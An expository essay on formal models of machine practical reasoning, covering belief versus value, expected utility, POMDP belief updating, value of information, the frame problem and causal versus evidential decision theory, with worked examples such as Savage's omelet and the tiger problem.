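# Balancing values against perceived reality in formal models of machine practical reasoning

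## What practical reasoning is and what a formal model of it contains

Practical reasoning is reasoning about what to do. People do it when they order from a menu or work out how to get to the airport, and a scheduling program does something like it when it assigns a factory's orders to machines. A formal model describes this reasoning in logic or mathematics, precisely enough for someone to check whether a conclusion follows or for a computer to do the reasoning. Thomason (2016), in *The Formalization of Practical Reasoning*, lists five fields that can contribute: philosophy, logic, psychology, decision and game theory, and artificial intelligence. He thinks progress has been slow partly because people rarely bring these fields together.

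In this literature, an agent is anything that chooses among actions, whether a person, a robot or a program. To choose sensibly, it needs a picture of its situation, an idea of what each action would cause, and a ranking of the results. The ranking is not about facts, or at least not in the way the other two are. Philosophers noticed this difference long before anyone tried to build it into a machine.

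### Two kinds of reasoning, two directions of fit

Theoretical reasoning is reasoning about what is the case, such as why a bridge fell or whether it will rain. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Practical Reason* distinguishes it from practical reasoning by the reasons each uses. Reasons for belief are typically evidence that makes a proposition more likely, while reasons for action make an action more worth doing. Philosophers still disagree about whether practical reasoning ends in a belief about what one ought to do, an intention, or the action itself. Thomason, who is concerned with formalization, prefers the intention.

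The best-known illustration of the difference comes from the philosopher Elizabeth Anscombe's *Intention* (1957), and Searle retells it in *A Taxonomy of Illocutionary Acts*. A man goes round a supermarket with a shopping list from his wife: beans, butter, bacon, bread. A detective follows him and writes down everything he takes. The two lists should end up identical, but they have different purposes. Suppose the man took pork chops instead of bacon. The detective can correct his list by replacing "bacon" with "pork chops", but if the shopper makes the same change to his own list, he still has no bacon. Searle calls this difference direction of fit, because the detective's list is supposed to match the world, while the world is supposed to match the shopper's list.

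Searle was classifying things people do with words, such as assertions and promises, but the idea also applies to states of mind. According to the Routledge Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Anscombe herself compared practical thought to the shopping list and non-practical thought to the detective's. Someone who discovers that a belief is false has reason to drop it, but someone who intends to go shopping on Wednesday has no reason to drop that intention on discovering that they have not yet gone. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy calls the metaphor influential but controversial, and there are several competing accounts of it. A modest version, which specifies only what to change when mind and world disagree, is enough for a formal model.

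Even the modest version allows well-informed, rational agents to disagree about what to do. Atkinson and Bench-Capon, in *Value-based Argumentation*, point out that there is one actual world with one history, so a question about the present or past has a right answer, which complete information should settle. Letting values influence that answer would be wishful thinking. But there are many possible futures, and two such agents can want different ones, as when one prefers equality and the other economic growth. I would not read this as a line between past and future, though.

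Whether a rotten egg would spoil an omelet is a question about the future, but it still has a right answer. Only the preference among reachable futures depends on values.

A few terms recur in every model. A *belief* is what the agent takes, rightly or wrongly, to be true or probable. A *desire* is a pull towards some state of affairs, which may be unattainable or may conflict with another desire. A *goal* is a desire the agent has chosen to pursue, and an *intention* is a goal or plan it has committed to, so later plans have to fit with it. *Values* are lasting considerations, such as safety or fairness, that actions and outcomes promote or demote. In one of Thomason's examples, a diner craves dessert but has resolved to eat less. The craving is a desire, the resolution is an intention, and health is presumably the value behind the resolution.

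### Aristotle's doctor

Aristotle describes a doctor who reasons backwards from health to something he can do with his hands. In the 1960s the philosopher Anthony Kenny set the reasoning out as an argument, which Thomason reproduces. Slightly reworded, with "humors" for the bodily fluids of ancient medicine, it runs:

- This man is to recover.
- If his humors balance, he will recover.
- If he gets warm, his humors will balance.
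- If I rub him, he will get warm.
- So I'll rub him.

The doctor seems to be reasoning well, but his argument is invalid in ordinary deductive logic. If P stands for the recovery, Q for the balanced humors, R for the warmth and S for the rubbing, the premises are P, Q→P, R→Q and S→R, and the conclusion is S. When P is true and the other three are false, the conclusion is false but every premise is true, because an "if–then" statement with a false first half counts as true in this logic. This is the case in which the man recovers without any rubbing.

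The translation's second fault is that it treats the recovery as a fact, when it is what the doctor is trying to bring about. Thomason remarks that the first premise does not look like a straightforward statement. In Anscombe's terms, the translation has copied an item from the shopper's list into the detective's.

Georg Henrik von Wright, a philosopher and logician, repaired the argument by strengthening its premises. In his version, the man will not recover unless his humors balance, they will not balance unless he gets warm, and he will not get warm unless the doctor rubs him. This reverses the implications (P→Q, Q→R, R→S), so S follows from P in three steps. But such premises are usually false. A doctor can also warm a patient with blankets or a hot bath, for example. Thomason objects that choosing between alternative means is characteristic of this kind of reasoning, so a logic that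 assumes a single means omits something important.

*A semantics for means-end relations* (Hughes, Kroes and Zwart, 2006) distinguishes three kinds of means. An action is a weakly sufficient means if it may bring about the end, a sufficient means if it will, and a necessary means if the end will not come about without it. Aristotle's doctor has found a sufficient means, while von Wright's has found a necessary one. The fact that an action is necessary for an end is, by itself, a poor reason to take it. In *The Practicality of Practical Inference*, Small (2022) gives the example of a driver who must start the car to get to work, but has no reason to start it if the garage door is stuck.

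One could try to save von Wright's approach by making the end more specific. Perhaps the doctor wanted to heal the man as gently as possible, and rubbing was the only way to do that. Small allows that some cases may be like this but denies that all are. A hungry person who eats a sandwich could have eaten something else, and may have had no further aim that required the sandwich. If the only evidence for a more specific aim is that the person chose the sandwich, citing that aim doesn't explain the choice.

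Kenny's own solution was a special logic for plans, which preserves satisfactoriness where ordinary logic preserves truth. It reverses the direction of ordinary inference, so if A entails B, one may infer "let A be so" from "let B be so". Given the three conditionals, rubbing the man entails that he recovers, so "let him recover" licenses "let me rub him". Small reports three objections from Anscombe. The logic excludes inferences to means that are merely necessary, though these are also good inferences. It also allows absurd additions. Since "he recovers and the house burns down" entails "he recovers", the doctor may go from wanting the recovery to planning both. As *On the so-called Logic of Practical Inference* (2004) records, Kenny came to agree with Anscombe that his logic needed an accompanying logic of the description of action, and was only a "wish-fulfilment logic" without one.

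Anscombe's third objection matters most for machines. She thought practical reasoning needed no special logic, because the same conditionals serve both practical and theoretical reasoning. In her example, plants grow spectacularly if they feed on certain substances, and they feed on those substances if the soil contains them. An observer who finds the substances in the soil can predict the growth. A gardener who wants the growth can reason backward through the same two conditionals and decide to add the substances. Small thinks that practical reasoning does have its own form, which its use explains, but the example holds even if that is true. An agent can use the same causal knowledge for prediction and planning, and has no reason to revise that knowledge when its goals change.

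Anscombe also kept the want out of the premises. Someone who wants a Jersey cow reasons from the fact that the Hereford market has good ones to the action of going there. The want determines the direction of the reasoning, so a person who wanted to ruin the farm might stay away from Hereford because of the same fact. A desire can still be one of the facts a person reasons from. In another of Anscombe's examples, a woman sees a psychiatrist because she wants to kill her parents. She treats that want as a fact to be dealt with, and acts on a different desire, to be rid of the trouble.

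The doctor's conclusion is still not secure, because practical reasoning is defeasible, meaning that a further premise can block a conclusion that was reasonable without it. If the patient's skin is burned, the doctor should not rub him, although every original premise still holds. A deductively valid argument, by contrast, stays valid whatever premises one adds. The doctor's argument also leaves out how likely the rubbing is to work and what else is at stake, both of which decision theory represents as numbers.

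### Savage's omelet and the three parts of a model

The standard small example comes from the statistician Leonard Savage's *Foundations of Statistics* (1972). Five good eggs are already in a bowl, and a sixth may be rotten. The cook can break the sixth egg into the bowl, break it into a saucer to inspect it, or throw it away unbroken.

Savage describes the problem with three terms. A *state* is a description of the world that includes everything relevant, and here the two states are that the egg is good and that it is rotten. A *consequence* is anything that may happen to the person. An *act* is a function that assigns a consequence to each state, so breaking the egg into the bowl is the function that pairs "good" with a six-egg omelet and "rotten" with no omelet and five wasted eggs.

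Savage's table of consequences has no numbers in it, so we have to add some. Let p be the *probability* that the egg is rotten, meaning the cook's degree of belief that it is, from 0 to 1. Let each consequence have a *utility*, a number that is higher the better the cook ranks that consequence.

| Act | Egg good | Egg rotten | Expected utility at p = 0.2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Break into bowl | six-egg omelet: 6 | no omelet, five good eggs lost: 0 | 4.8 |
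| Break into saucer | six-egg omelet, saucer to wash: 5.5 | five-egg omelet, saucer to wash: 4.5 | 5.3 |
| Throw away | five-egg omelet, good egg wasted: 4.8 | five-egg omelet: 5 | 4.84 |

The *expected utility* of an act is the average of its utilities, weighted by the probabilities of the states. For the bowl it is 0.8 × 6 + 0.2 × 0 = 4.8, and for the saucer 0.8 × 5.5 + 0.2 × 4.5 = 5.3. In general, for an act a,

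EU(a) = Σ P(s) × U(c(a, s)),

where the sum runs over the states s, and c(a, s) is the consequence of act a in state s. In the standard model, as the textbook *Belief, Desire, and Rational Choice* presents it, a rational agent chooses an act with the greatest expected utility. One can read this as an ideal for agents or as a description of how people behave, and it is a much-disputed description. On either reading the principle picks out an act and leaves open how the agent arrives at it. A cook who reaches for the saucer out of habit conforms to it as well as one who does the sum.

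Each factor in the formula belongs to a different part of the model. P(s) is perceived reality, because the 0.2 is the cook's estimate and may be wrong. If only one such egg in twenty is rotten, the bowl is actually the better choice, though the saucer is still the reasonable choice for someone who believes 0.2. The function c(a, s) links actions to effects and contains the claim that one rotten egg ruins the whole bowl. U represents the cook's preferences. It contains the 6 and the 0, the half unit he would give up to avoid washing a saucer, and the fifth of a unit he loses when an egg is wasted. The 5.3 depends on all three parts.

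The boundary between the first two parts can move, because uncertainty about an action's effects can be treated as uncertainty about the state of the world. Savage proposes that a cook who does not know whether one bad egg spoils an omelet can distinguish four states instead of two, one for each combination of the egg's condition and the answer to that question. Where the boundary falls matters little, because both parts have the detective's direction of fit, and the cook can correct them by inspecting eggs or learning to cook. Utilities are different, because inspecting an egg could not show that the cook is wrong to dislike washing up.

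A number can easily be assigned to the wrong part of the model. The bowl has expected utility 6 − 6p and the saucer 5.5 − p, so the two tie at p = 0.1. Below that the cook should use the bowl, and above it the saucer, until p passes about 0.58 and throwing the egg away becomes best. The 0.1 follows from the utilities and the table of consequences, and it is the highest risk the cook should accept to avoid using a saucer. It contains no evidence about this egg, although it looks like a probability.

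Thomason considers the omelet an easy case because someone has already reduced it to a few variables. He doubts that something like a factory schedule has a single coherent utility function, and he thinks much practical reasoning is inference rather than calculation. But a logical model also needs the same three parts in some form, and it carries the same danger. A cook who longs for a six-egg omelet may give that outcome a higher utility, and may let his preferences decide whether checking the egg is worth a dirty saucer. He must not let that longing lower p, the probability that the egg is bad. The two adjustments can lead to the same act, and inside a machine both are only changes to stored numbers. The problem is how to let values guide what an agent does without distorting its picture of the facts.

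## Perceived reality: evidence, belief and when to look again

Savage's example simply gives the cook a belief, with probability 0.2, that the egg is rotten. A machine has to work out what to believe from its sensors and the information its designers gave it. It can act only on those beliefs, so a robot that mistakes a closed glass door for an open one will drive into the glass, however well it plans.

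Pollock's *Perceiving and Reasoning about a Changing World* describes three difficulties that any such agent faces. Appearances can mislead. Perception samples only a few places at a few moments, so the agent must infer the rest. And the world keeps changing after the agent has looked. A formal model therefore needs to represent beliefs that may be wrong. One common approach gives the agent a set of statements it accepts for now and can withdraw later. Another assigns a probability to each possible state of the world.

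### Beliefs that an agent can withdraw

Pollock built his version into a reasoning program named OSCAR. It starts from percepts, which are what perception delivers before the agent has formed any belief. A percept at time t with the content P gives the agent a defeasible reason to believe that P was true at t. The belief includes the time because a robot that sees that a door is open at noon and shut at one o'clock would contradict itself if it recorded only "open" and "shut". With times attached, the two beliefs are compatible, and together they imply that the door has moved.

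Other information can defeat the inference from percept to belief in two ways. Suppose a wall looks red. If a reliable witness says it is white, the agent has a reason to deny that it is red, which Pollock calls a rebutting defeater. If the agent discovers that it is wearing rose-colored glasses, it has an undercutting defeater, which weakens the link between looking red and being red but gives no reason to think the wall is another color. If perception is less reliable than usual but still better than chance, Pollock's rules let the agent keep the conclusion with less confidence.

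Reasons for belief can also conflict when the agent's perception is working properly. In *Desires and Defaults*, Thomason (2010) has a reason to believe that his porch light is off, because he asked his daughter to turn it off, and a reason to believe that it is on, because it was on when he last saw it. He concludes that it is off, since his daughter is pretty reliable. This belief then limits his plans, because he will not plan to turn off a light that he believes is already off.

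Thomason represents such reasons as default rules, whose conclusions the agent draws unless something contradicts them. Here the rules support two coherent sets of beliefs, one with the light on and one with it off. He finds no simple logical criterion for choosing between them. The choice depends on a further fact, the daughter's reliability.

The porch light is a case of conflicting evidence. If he had just moved in and had never seen the light or asked anyone about it, he would also be unsure whether it was on, but because evidence was missing. Thomason points out that someone with missing evidence needs to acquire a belief, while someone with conflicting evidence needs to give one up. Going outside to look would help in both cases, which is perhaps why they are easy to confuse. But in the original case, looking would help by showing him which of his two reasons to discard.

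He also works through both cases with toy blocks on a table. In one, a program has some reason to believe that block A is on block C and some reason to believe that block B is on C, though only one block fits there. Its goal is to clear C. One plan moves A and the other moves B. The program should not choose between them by comparing their utilities, since the more attractive plan may rest on the false belief. If a failed attempt would do no harm, it can try one plan and keep the other in reserve. If acting on a false belief would be disastrous, Thomason says, an agent must not act on its first-glance beliefs.

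In the other blocks case, the program has a desire for A to be on B, but its only information about the blocks' positions is that A is on the table. Thomason's logic produces no plan. He calls the example a bit unnatural, but it shows that the logic lacks actions for finding things out. He suggests adding either sensing actions or probabilities.

Conflicting evidence also shows how choosing a belief differs from choosing an action. In Pollock's *Rational Cognition*, two equally trusted people disagree about whether it is raining, and the reasonable response is to withhold belief. In a medieval tale, Buridan's ass starves between two equally good bales of hay because it cannot choose, though the reasonable response is to pick one at random. The program with the blocks can do both if it tries moving A first without believing that A is the block on C.

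### A belief state and how to update it

Withholding belief discards information about how likely each possibility is. Someone who is agnostic about rain still has to decide whether to take an umbrella, and a 5% chance of rain calls for a different choice from a 60% chance. Kaelbling, Littman and Cassandra (1998), in *Planning and acting in partially observable stochastic domains*, describe a robot in an office building whose movements sometimes overshoot and whose sensors sometimes confuse a corridor with a corner. The robot might be almost certain that it is in the northeast corner of either the fourth or the seventh floor. A single best guess would hide its need to find out which floor it is on.

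Their model is the partially observable Markov decision process, or POMDP. "Markov" means that what happens next depends only on the present state and the action, and "partially observable" means that the agent cannot see the state directly. Besides lists of the possible states, actions and observations, a POMDP contains three functions:

- The *transition model* T(s, a, s′) is the probability that action a, taken in state s, leads to state s′.
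- The *observation model* O(s′, a, o) is the probability that the agent observes o after action a has led to s′.
- The *reward* R(s, a) is a number for how good it is to take action a in state s.

The agent keeps a *belief state* b, which assigns a probability to every state. After taking action a and observing o, it computes a new belief state b′ by Bayes' rule:

b′(s′) = O(s′, a, o) × [Σ T(s, a, s′) × b(s)] ÷ P(o | a, b)

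The sum over the states s where the agent might have been gives the probability of being in s′ before the agent takes the new observation into account. Multiplying by O shifts weight toward the states in which that observation was more likely. Dividing by P(o | a, b), the overall probability of the observation, makes the new probabilities add up to 1. The reward R does not appear in this formula.

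Kaelbling and colleagues illustrate the update with a robot in a row of four squares. The third square from the left is its goal, and the robot can recognize the goal but cannot tell the other squares apart. When it tries to move, it goes the intended way nine times in ten and the opposite way otherwise, and if it runs into the end of the row it stays where it is. At first it assigns a probability of one third to being in each of squares 1, 2 and 4.

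The agent moves east and does not see the goal. Its probabilities of being in each square are now 0.10 for square 1, 0.45 for square 2 and 0.45 for square 4. If it moves east again and still does not see the goal, the probability for square 4 rises to about 0.74. Failing to see something is also evidence, provided that the agent knows how likely it was to see it.

In this design, a state estimator updates the belief state and a policy chooses an action from it. The policy needs an expected reward for each action, Σ b(s) × R(s, a). Kaelbling and colleagues argue that this is the true expected reward, because the estimator uses correct transition and observation models and the belief state therefore gives the true probability of each state. The agent is not rewarded for merely believing that it is somewhere good, although it can look that way. This argument depends entirely on the models being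 correct. If the observation model gave too much weight to favourable observations, the agent would expect rewards that it was not going to get.

### The tiger problem

The same three researchers use a small example to show how such an agent decides when it knows enough. One of two doors hides a tiger and the other a reward. Opening the reward door scores 10, and opening the tiger door scores −100. The agent can also listen, which scores −1 and indicates the correct door 85% of the time. Once it opens a door, the game starts again with the tiger placed at random.

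At first each door has probability 0.5, so opening one is worth (10 − 100)/2 = −45. Suppose the agent listens and hears the tiger on the left. Its belief that the tiger is on the left rises to 0.85. The right-hand door is now the safer one, but opening it is worth 0.85 × 10 − 0.15 × 100 = −6.5. After a second report of the tiger on the left, the belief is

0.85² ÷ (0.85² + 0.15²) ≈ 0.97,

and opening the right-hand door is worth about +6.7.

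How the agent should use this belief depends on the stakes. The table adds two variants of the game, with penalties of 10 and 1,000 for meeting the tiger.

| Reports in agreement | Belief about the tiger's side | Opening the safer door, tiger costs 10 | Tiger costs 100 | Tiger costs 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.5 | 0 | −45 | −495 |
| 1 | 0.85 | 7 | −6.5 | −141.5 |
| 2 | 0.97 | 9.4 | 6.7 | −20.5 |
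| 3 | 0.995 | 9.9 | 9.4 | 4.5 |

One report is enough to make opening a door worthwhile when the penalty for finding the tiger is 10, but three are needed when the penalty is 1,000. The same reports produce the same belief in every version, because a more dangerous tiger is no more likely to be behind either door. If the agent has only one action left in the original game, it should open a door when its belief that the tiger is behind the other one exceeds 0.9, and otherwise listen. This threshold, like the cook's 0.1, comes from the payoffs.

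Kaelbling and colleagues find that the best long-run policy is to keep listening until one side is two reports ahead. If listening is accurate only 65% of the time, the agent needs a lead of five. A lead of four would bring its belief to about 0.92, but opening a door would be worth only about 1.5, so the agent does better to keep listening.

The belief depends only on how many more reports favour one side than the other, because a report on the left and a report on the right cancel exactly. After one of each, the belief returns to its starting value of 0.5, so the belief state does not distinguish conflicting evidence from missing evidence, as Thomason does. This doesn't matter in this game, because the agent should listen again in either case. It would matter if repeated disagreement could mean that the agent's hearing was faulty. To learn that from the disagreement, the agent would need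 a model in which the reliability of its hearing was uncertain.

### What a further look is worth

Information is valuable to an agent when it may change what the agent does. Suppose the agent in the original tiger game has one action left and can avoid both doors by listening, for a reward of −1. With no earlier reports, listening is the best choice. It is still the best choice after one report, because opening the door more likely to be safe has an expected reward of −6.5. A single report therefore has no value in this case, even though it moves the agent's belief about where the tiger is from 0.5 to 0.85.

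Two reports agree with probability 0.745, in which case the agent opens a door and expects about 6.7. Otherwise it avoids the doors and loses 1. Its average is 4.72, which is 5.72 more than the −1 it would get by always avoiding the doors, and it loses only 2 by listening twice. An agent that valued one report at a time, and stopped as soon as a report was not worth the loss from listening, would never listen.

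Looking never lowers expected utility if it is free, according to a theorem that the statistician I. J. Good published in 1967. Torsell (2024) sets out the proof in *Janina Hosiasson and the Value of Evidence*. Let f(j, k) be the probability of seeing result k multiplied by the expected utility of act j given that result. An agent that does not look must choose one act for all the results, so the highest utility it can expect is the largest value of Σₖ f(j, k) over all acts j. An agent that looks can choose the act with the largest f(j, k) for each result k. The sum of these maximums is never less than the total for the best single act, because the agent could still choose that act every time. The gain is zero if the same act would be best whatever the agent saw.

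Torsell traces earlier versions of Good's result to Savage and to an unpublished note by the philosopher Frank Ramsey, and a closely related form to a 1931 paper by the Polish logician Janina Hosiasson.

Schwarz, however, in *Counterexamples to Good's Theorem*, considers the theorem plainly false as usually stated. It needs at least the assumption that looking does not affect whether the available acts succeed. Opening the oven to see whether a soufflé has risen, for example, may make it collapse, so looking can do harm even if the cook has no other objection to opening the door. The theorem also assumes that the agent has precise probabilities. *Can free evidence be bad?* shows that it does not hold for agents with imprecise beliefs under the existing plausible decision theories for such agents.

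### Does accepting a belief require a value judgement?

The tiger agent assigns a probability to the tiger being on the left, and eventually opens a door without ever concluding that the tiger is there. Thomason's reasoner concludes that the porch light is off and plans as if that were true. In the 1950s, philosophers of science argued about whether anyone can go from a probability to a conclusion without making a value judgement.

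Rudner (1953), in *The Scientist Qua Scientist Makes Value Judgments*, argued that no one can. His argument runs roughly as follows:

1. Accepting and rejecting hypotheses is part of a scientist's work.
2. Evidence never completely verifies a hypothesis.
3. So a scientist who accepts a hypothesis must decide that the evidence for it is strong enough.
4. How strong is strong enough depends on how bad, ethically, it would be to make a mistake.
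5. So making value judgements is part of a scientist's work.

He compares a drug that may contain a lethal amount of poison with a batch of belt buckles that may be defective. We would want far more certainty before accepting that the drug is safe than before accepting that the buckles are sound. He also wonders how high a probability the Manhattan Project scientists required before accepting that the first atomic explosion would not set off an uncontrollable chain reaction.

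Jeffrey (1956), in *Valuation and Acceptance of Scientific Hypotheses*, agrees that acceptance would require value judgements, but rejects the first premise. He thinks scientists should assign probabilities to hypotheses and leave it to others to act on them. He imagines a batch of polio vaccine that may contain live virus. A doctor wants to give it to a child, and a vet wants to give it to a pet monkey. The evidence might be good enough for the monkey but not for the child, so no single verdict on whether the batch is safe can suit both. Applying the strictest standard to everyone would be wrong for the vet. But a single probability would serve them both, because each could combine it with the stakes of their own decision.

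People do seem able to act without accepting anything. Jeffrey discusses a skater who is four times as confident that the ice will hold as that it will break. If she would enjoy skating as much as she would dislike a soaking, she should skate. She must either skate or not, but her confidence that the ice will hold can stay at 0.8.

Rudner anticipated this reply and argued that to determine that a hypothesis has probability p is to accept another hypothesis, that its probability is p. Jeffrey answers that scientists need not accept hypotheses about probabilities either. The tiger agent partly supports Jeffrey, because it got its belief of 0.85 by applying a formula, without first weighing whether to accept the statement "the probability is 0.85". But the formula contains the reliability of listening, also 0.85, and a designer decided that the evidence for that figure was good enough to build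 it in. How much testing the figure needs depends on what the agent will do, so Rudner's argument still seems to apply to the designer.

Jeffrey admits that his view faces serious difficulties. It needs a satisfactory theory of how evidence makes hypotheses probable, and it bears little resemblance to scientific practice. Textbooks, for example, list Maxwell's equations as laws, without a probability attached. In the later paper *The scientist qua policy advisor makes value judgments*, Steele thinks that critics were right to find fault with Rudner's argument but defends a strengthened version of his conclusion for scientists who advise policy makers.

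The computational burden of Jeffrey's policy is easier to see in a machine. *Belief, Desire, and Rational Choice* calculates that describing a world with 50 logically independent yes-or-no facts takes about a quadrillion probabilities. Assuming that some facts are probabilistically independent reduces that number greatly, but exact updating is usually still out of reach. Some systems therefore vary the precision of their calculations and put more effort into them when more is at stake. Treating a likely statement as true is a cruder way to save effort. Thomason recommends it only where the consequences of acting on a false assumption would be bearable, and he leaves risk out of his logic.

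An agent that works with accepted beliefs needs a threshold for accepting them, and Rudner's fourth premise applies to that threshold. Suppose a household robot is 95% sure that a bottle contains water. That may be enough to water a plant but not to give a child a drink. If the robot stores only the sentence "the bottle contains water", it may later give the child a drink on evidence that was only good enough for watering the plant. The robot could avoid this by storing the 95%, or at least the purpose it accepted the sentence for, and checking again before it uses the sentence for something more dangerous.

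## From actions to effects

A household robot that believes a bottle contains water still has to know what will happen if it tips the bottle. In the omelet example, the cook could look up results in Savage's function c(a, s), a table with six entries. A robot that may take twenty actions in a row cannot store a table of every possible result, so it needs rules to work them out.

### The situation calculus

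In 1969 John McCarthy and Patrick Hayes set out what became the best-known logic for such rules, the situation calculus. A *situation* is the complete state of the world at one moment. A *fluent* is a property that can change between situations, such as a block's being on the table. The function result(a, s) gives the situation that follows when the agent performs action a in situation s. Since its output is another situation, the agent can apply it again, and

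Holds(f, result(a₂, result(a₁, s₀)))

means that fluent f holds after the agent starts in s₀ and performs a₁ and then a₂. An action's *preconditions* are the conditions that must hold for it to work, and its *effects* are the changes it makes.

In Thomason's two-block example, block B is on block A, A is on the table, and the agent wants A on B. His rule for moving a block x requires x to be clear, meaning no block is on top of it. The destination must be the table or another clear block, and x must not be there already. If these preconditions hold, x is at its destination after the move and no longer at its old place.

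The obvious plan is to move B to the table and then put A on B. The first move works because B is clear, and it leaves B on the table and A clear. Before the second move, the agent also needs to know that A is still on the table and B is still clear. It cannot derive either fact from the rule, because the rule covers only the block that moves.

### The frame problem

McCarthy and Hayes called this difficulty, of representing everything that an action leaves unchanged without listing it all, the frame problem. Thomason adds *frame axioms*, which state that moving one block leaves the other blocks where they were. This is manageable on a table with one kind of action. But a robot with 100 actions and 1,000 fluents could need almost 200,000 frame axioms, because nearly every pairing of an action with a fluent needs one axiom for the fluent staying true and another for it staying false. Most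 of them would state something obvious, such as that opening a door does not change the color of the walls.

In 1991 the logician Raymond Reiter showed how to replace them with one *successor-state axiom* for each fluent. It has the form:

f holds after action a if and only if a makes f true, or f already held and a does not make it false.

For the blocks, x is on y after an action if and only if the action moved x to y, or x was already on y and the action did not move it elsewhere. The agent can now infer that A stays on the table while B moves. The robot with 1,000 fluents needs 1,000 of these axioms, plus one precondition axiom for each action.

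These axioms can be this short only because they assume that the modeller has listed every way each fluent can change. If a child moves the blocks, an agent with these axioms will wrongly conclude that the blocks are where it left them. Other formalisms treat persistence as a default rule, so an agent assumes that things stay as they are until it has a reason to think otherwise. In either case, the agent can be wrong about what its actions leave unchanged as well as about what they change.

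### Attempts that fail

Reiter's axioms apply only to actions whose preconditions hold. Thomason complains that planning formalisms in general neglect what happens when an agent tries an action whose preconditions do not hold. This matters because an agent with fallible beliefs will sometimes make such attempts. For example, the program that was unsure which block was on C can fall back on its second plan only if the failed first one has left the blocks undisturbed. They would be undisturbed if the gripper closed on empty air, but it might instead have knocked over the stack.

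The transition model of a POMDP can represent failure directly, because it covers every action in every state, including a robot's attempt to move past the end of its row. A logical model could do something similar by including an action of *trying* to move a block, with effects that depend on whether the block is free. Someone still has to work out those effects. Researchers have used cracking an egg into a bowl as a test problem for common-sense reasoning, and Thomason notes that there are many ways to get it wrong, though most people do it almost without thinking. Savage took for granted in his table that the cook could do it.

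### When an action is only a sign of its outcome

An agent could instead estimate the effects of its actions from records of what followed them, but an outcome can regularly follow an action without being caused by it.

Suppose it rains on 30% of days, and an agent carries an umbrella mostly when the forecast is bad. Its records show rain on 80% of the days when it carried the umbrella and on 10% of the days when it didn't. A dry day is worth 10 without the umbrella and 9 with it, since carrying it is a nuisance. A rainy day is worth 4 with the umbrella and 0 without it.

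If the agent uses the probabilities of rain given each act, it gets:

- carrying: 0.8 × 4 + 0.2 × 9 = 5
- leaving: 0.1 × 0 + 0.9 × 10 = 9

Leaving the umbrella looks far better. But carrying an umbrella does not cause rain, so the agent should use 0.3 for both acts:

- carrying: 0.3 × 4 + 0.7 × 9 = 7.5
- leaving: 0.3 × 0 + 0.7 × 10 = 7

Now carrying is better. The following invented records, covering 700 days, fit all the figures above and show where the first calculation goes wrong.

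| Forecast | Days | Umbrella carried | Umbrella left | Chance of rain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bad | 245 | 195 | 50 | 0.82 |
| Good | 455 | 5 | 450 | 0.02 |

The first calculation compares carrying the umbrella on mostly bad days with leaving it at home on mostly good ones. If the agent acted on this result and always left the umbrella at home, it would average 7, not 9, because it would then be without the umbrella on the bad days too.

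The computer scientist Judea Pearl introduced a notation for the difference. P(rain | carry) is the probability of rain on the days when the agent happens to carry the umbrella. P(rain | do(carry)) is the probability of rain if something makes the agent carry it, whatever the forecast. To compute the second, one needs a *causal Bayesian network*, which is a diagram of which variables directly influence which, with a probability for each variable given its direct causes. Here the coming weather influences the forecast, and the forecast influences the agent:

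P(rain, forecast, carry) = P(rain) × P(forecast | rain) × P(carry | forecast)

In *Robust agents learn causal world models*, Richens and Everitt (2024) set out the rule that an intervention deletes the factor for the variable it sets and leaves the others unchanged. Deleting P(carry | forecast) leaves P(rain) × P(forecast | rain), and summing over the forecasts gives P(rain), which is 0.3. The agent could also find this figure by tossing a coin each morning to decide whether to take the umbrella. Its choice would then not depend on the forecast, and in the long run it would rain on 30% of both the days with the umbrella and the days without it.

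### Causal and evidential decision theory

Under *evidential decision theory*, an agent should weight outcomes by P(outcome | act), as in the first calculation. Jeffrey gave the theory its standard form in the 1960s. *Causal decision theory* instead uses the probability that the act would bring about the outcome, written P(outcome | do(act)) in Pearl's notation.

In 1981 the philosopher David Lewis, a causal decision theorist, objected that the evidential theory recommends "managing the news". An agent that leaves its umbrella at home because dry days tend to follow is arranging to receive good news about the weather, which it cannot control. This differs from wishful thinking, because the agent may be right that rain is less likely on days when it leaves the umbrella. According to Lewis, its mistake is to count a favourable sign as a benefit of the act.

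Evidentialists reply that the agent should use everything it knows, including its own reasons. If it has seen a bad forecast, the chance of rain is 0.82 whether or not it takes the umbrella, so its choice gives no further information about the weather. The forecast *screens off* the act from the rain. On the evidential calculation, taking the umbrella is then worth 4.9 and leaving it behind is worth 1.8. After a good forecast, the values are 8.9 and 9.8. The causal theory gives the same four figures, so both theories recommend taking the umbrella only when the forecast is bad.

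I think this reply settles the umbrella case for an agent that knows why it is inclined to carry one. Lewis answered that decision theory should also advise agents who are not fully rational and may not know their own minds. A machine can easily be in that position. If its records cover only umbrella carrying and rain, it has no forecast to consider, and the evidential calculation again gives 5 and 9. A causal decision theorist with those records would also have trouble, because the records alone do not show whether carrying an umbrella causes rain.

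In some cases, knowing one's reasons may not help. In Newcomb's problem, a very reliable predictor has put a million dollars in a closed box if it predicted that the agent would take only that box, and nothing if it predicted that the agent would also take an open box containing a thousand dollars. The causal theory recommends taking both boxes, because this always yields a thousand dollars more than the closed box already contains. The evidential theory usually recommends taking only the closed box, because nearly all agents who do so get the million. Philosophers still disagree about which choice is right.

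### What robust behaviour implies

Richens and Everitt show that an agent needs a causal model, not just good habits, if it has to cope with enough changes in its environment. Their agent makes one kind of decision while interventions alter the variables around it. Each intervention sets or shifts a variable regardless of the others' values, and several can be mixed at random. The agent learns which change has occurred and must then choose well without retraining.

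They prove that if the agent chooses optimally after every such change, then for almost all decision tasks its choices are enough to identify the entire causal network of the variables that affect its utility, including those it cannot observe. An Alignment Forum post, *summary of robust agents learn causal world model*, gives the intuition. To control its utility despite disturbances, the agent must account for whatever directly influences that utility, whatever influences those things, and so on.

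The umbrella example shows how choices can reveal probabilities. With the utilities above, carrying is better whenever the chance of rain exceeds 0.2. Suppose an agent sees no forecast, and someone tells it that the weather has been forced to stay dry with probability q and otherwise left alone. The chance of rain is now 0.3 × (1 − q), which falls to 0.2 when q is one third. An observer who knows the agent's utilities and sees it stop carrying the umbrella when q reaches one third can calculate that the original chance of rain was 0.3. Richens and Everitt similarly prove their result by finding the mixtures of interventions at which the best choice changes.

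If the agent is only nearly optimal, the observer can recover an approximate network, which may omit weak causal links. Richens and Everitt also prove a converse, that an approximately correct causal model is enough to find good choices after such changes, for any utility function over the same variables.

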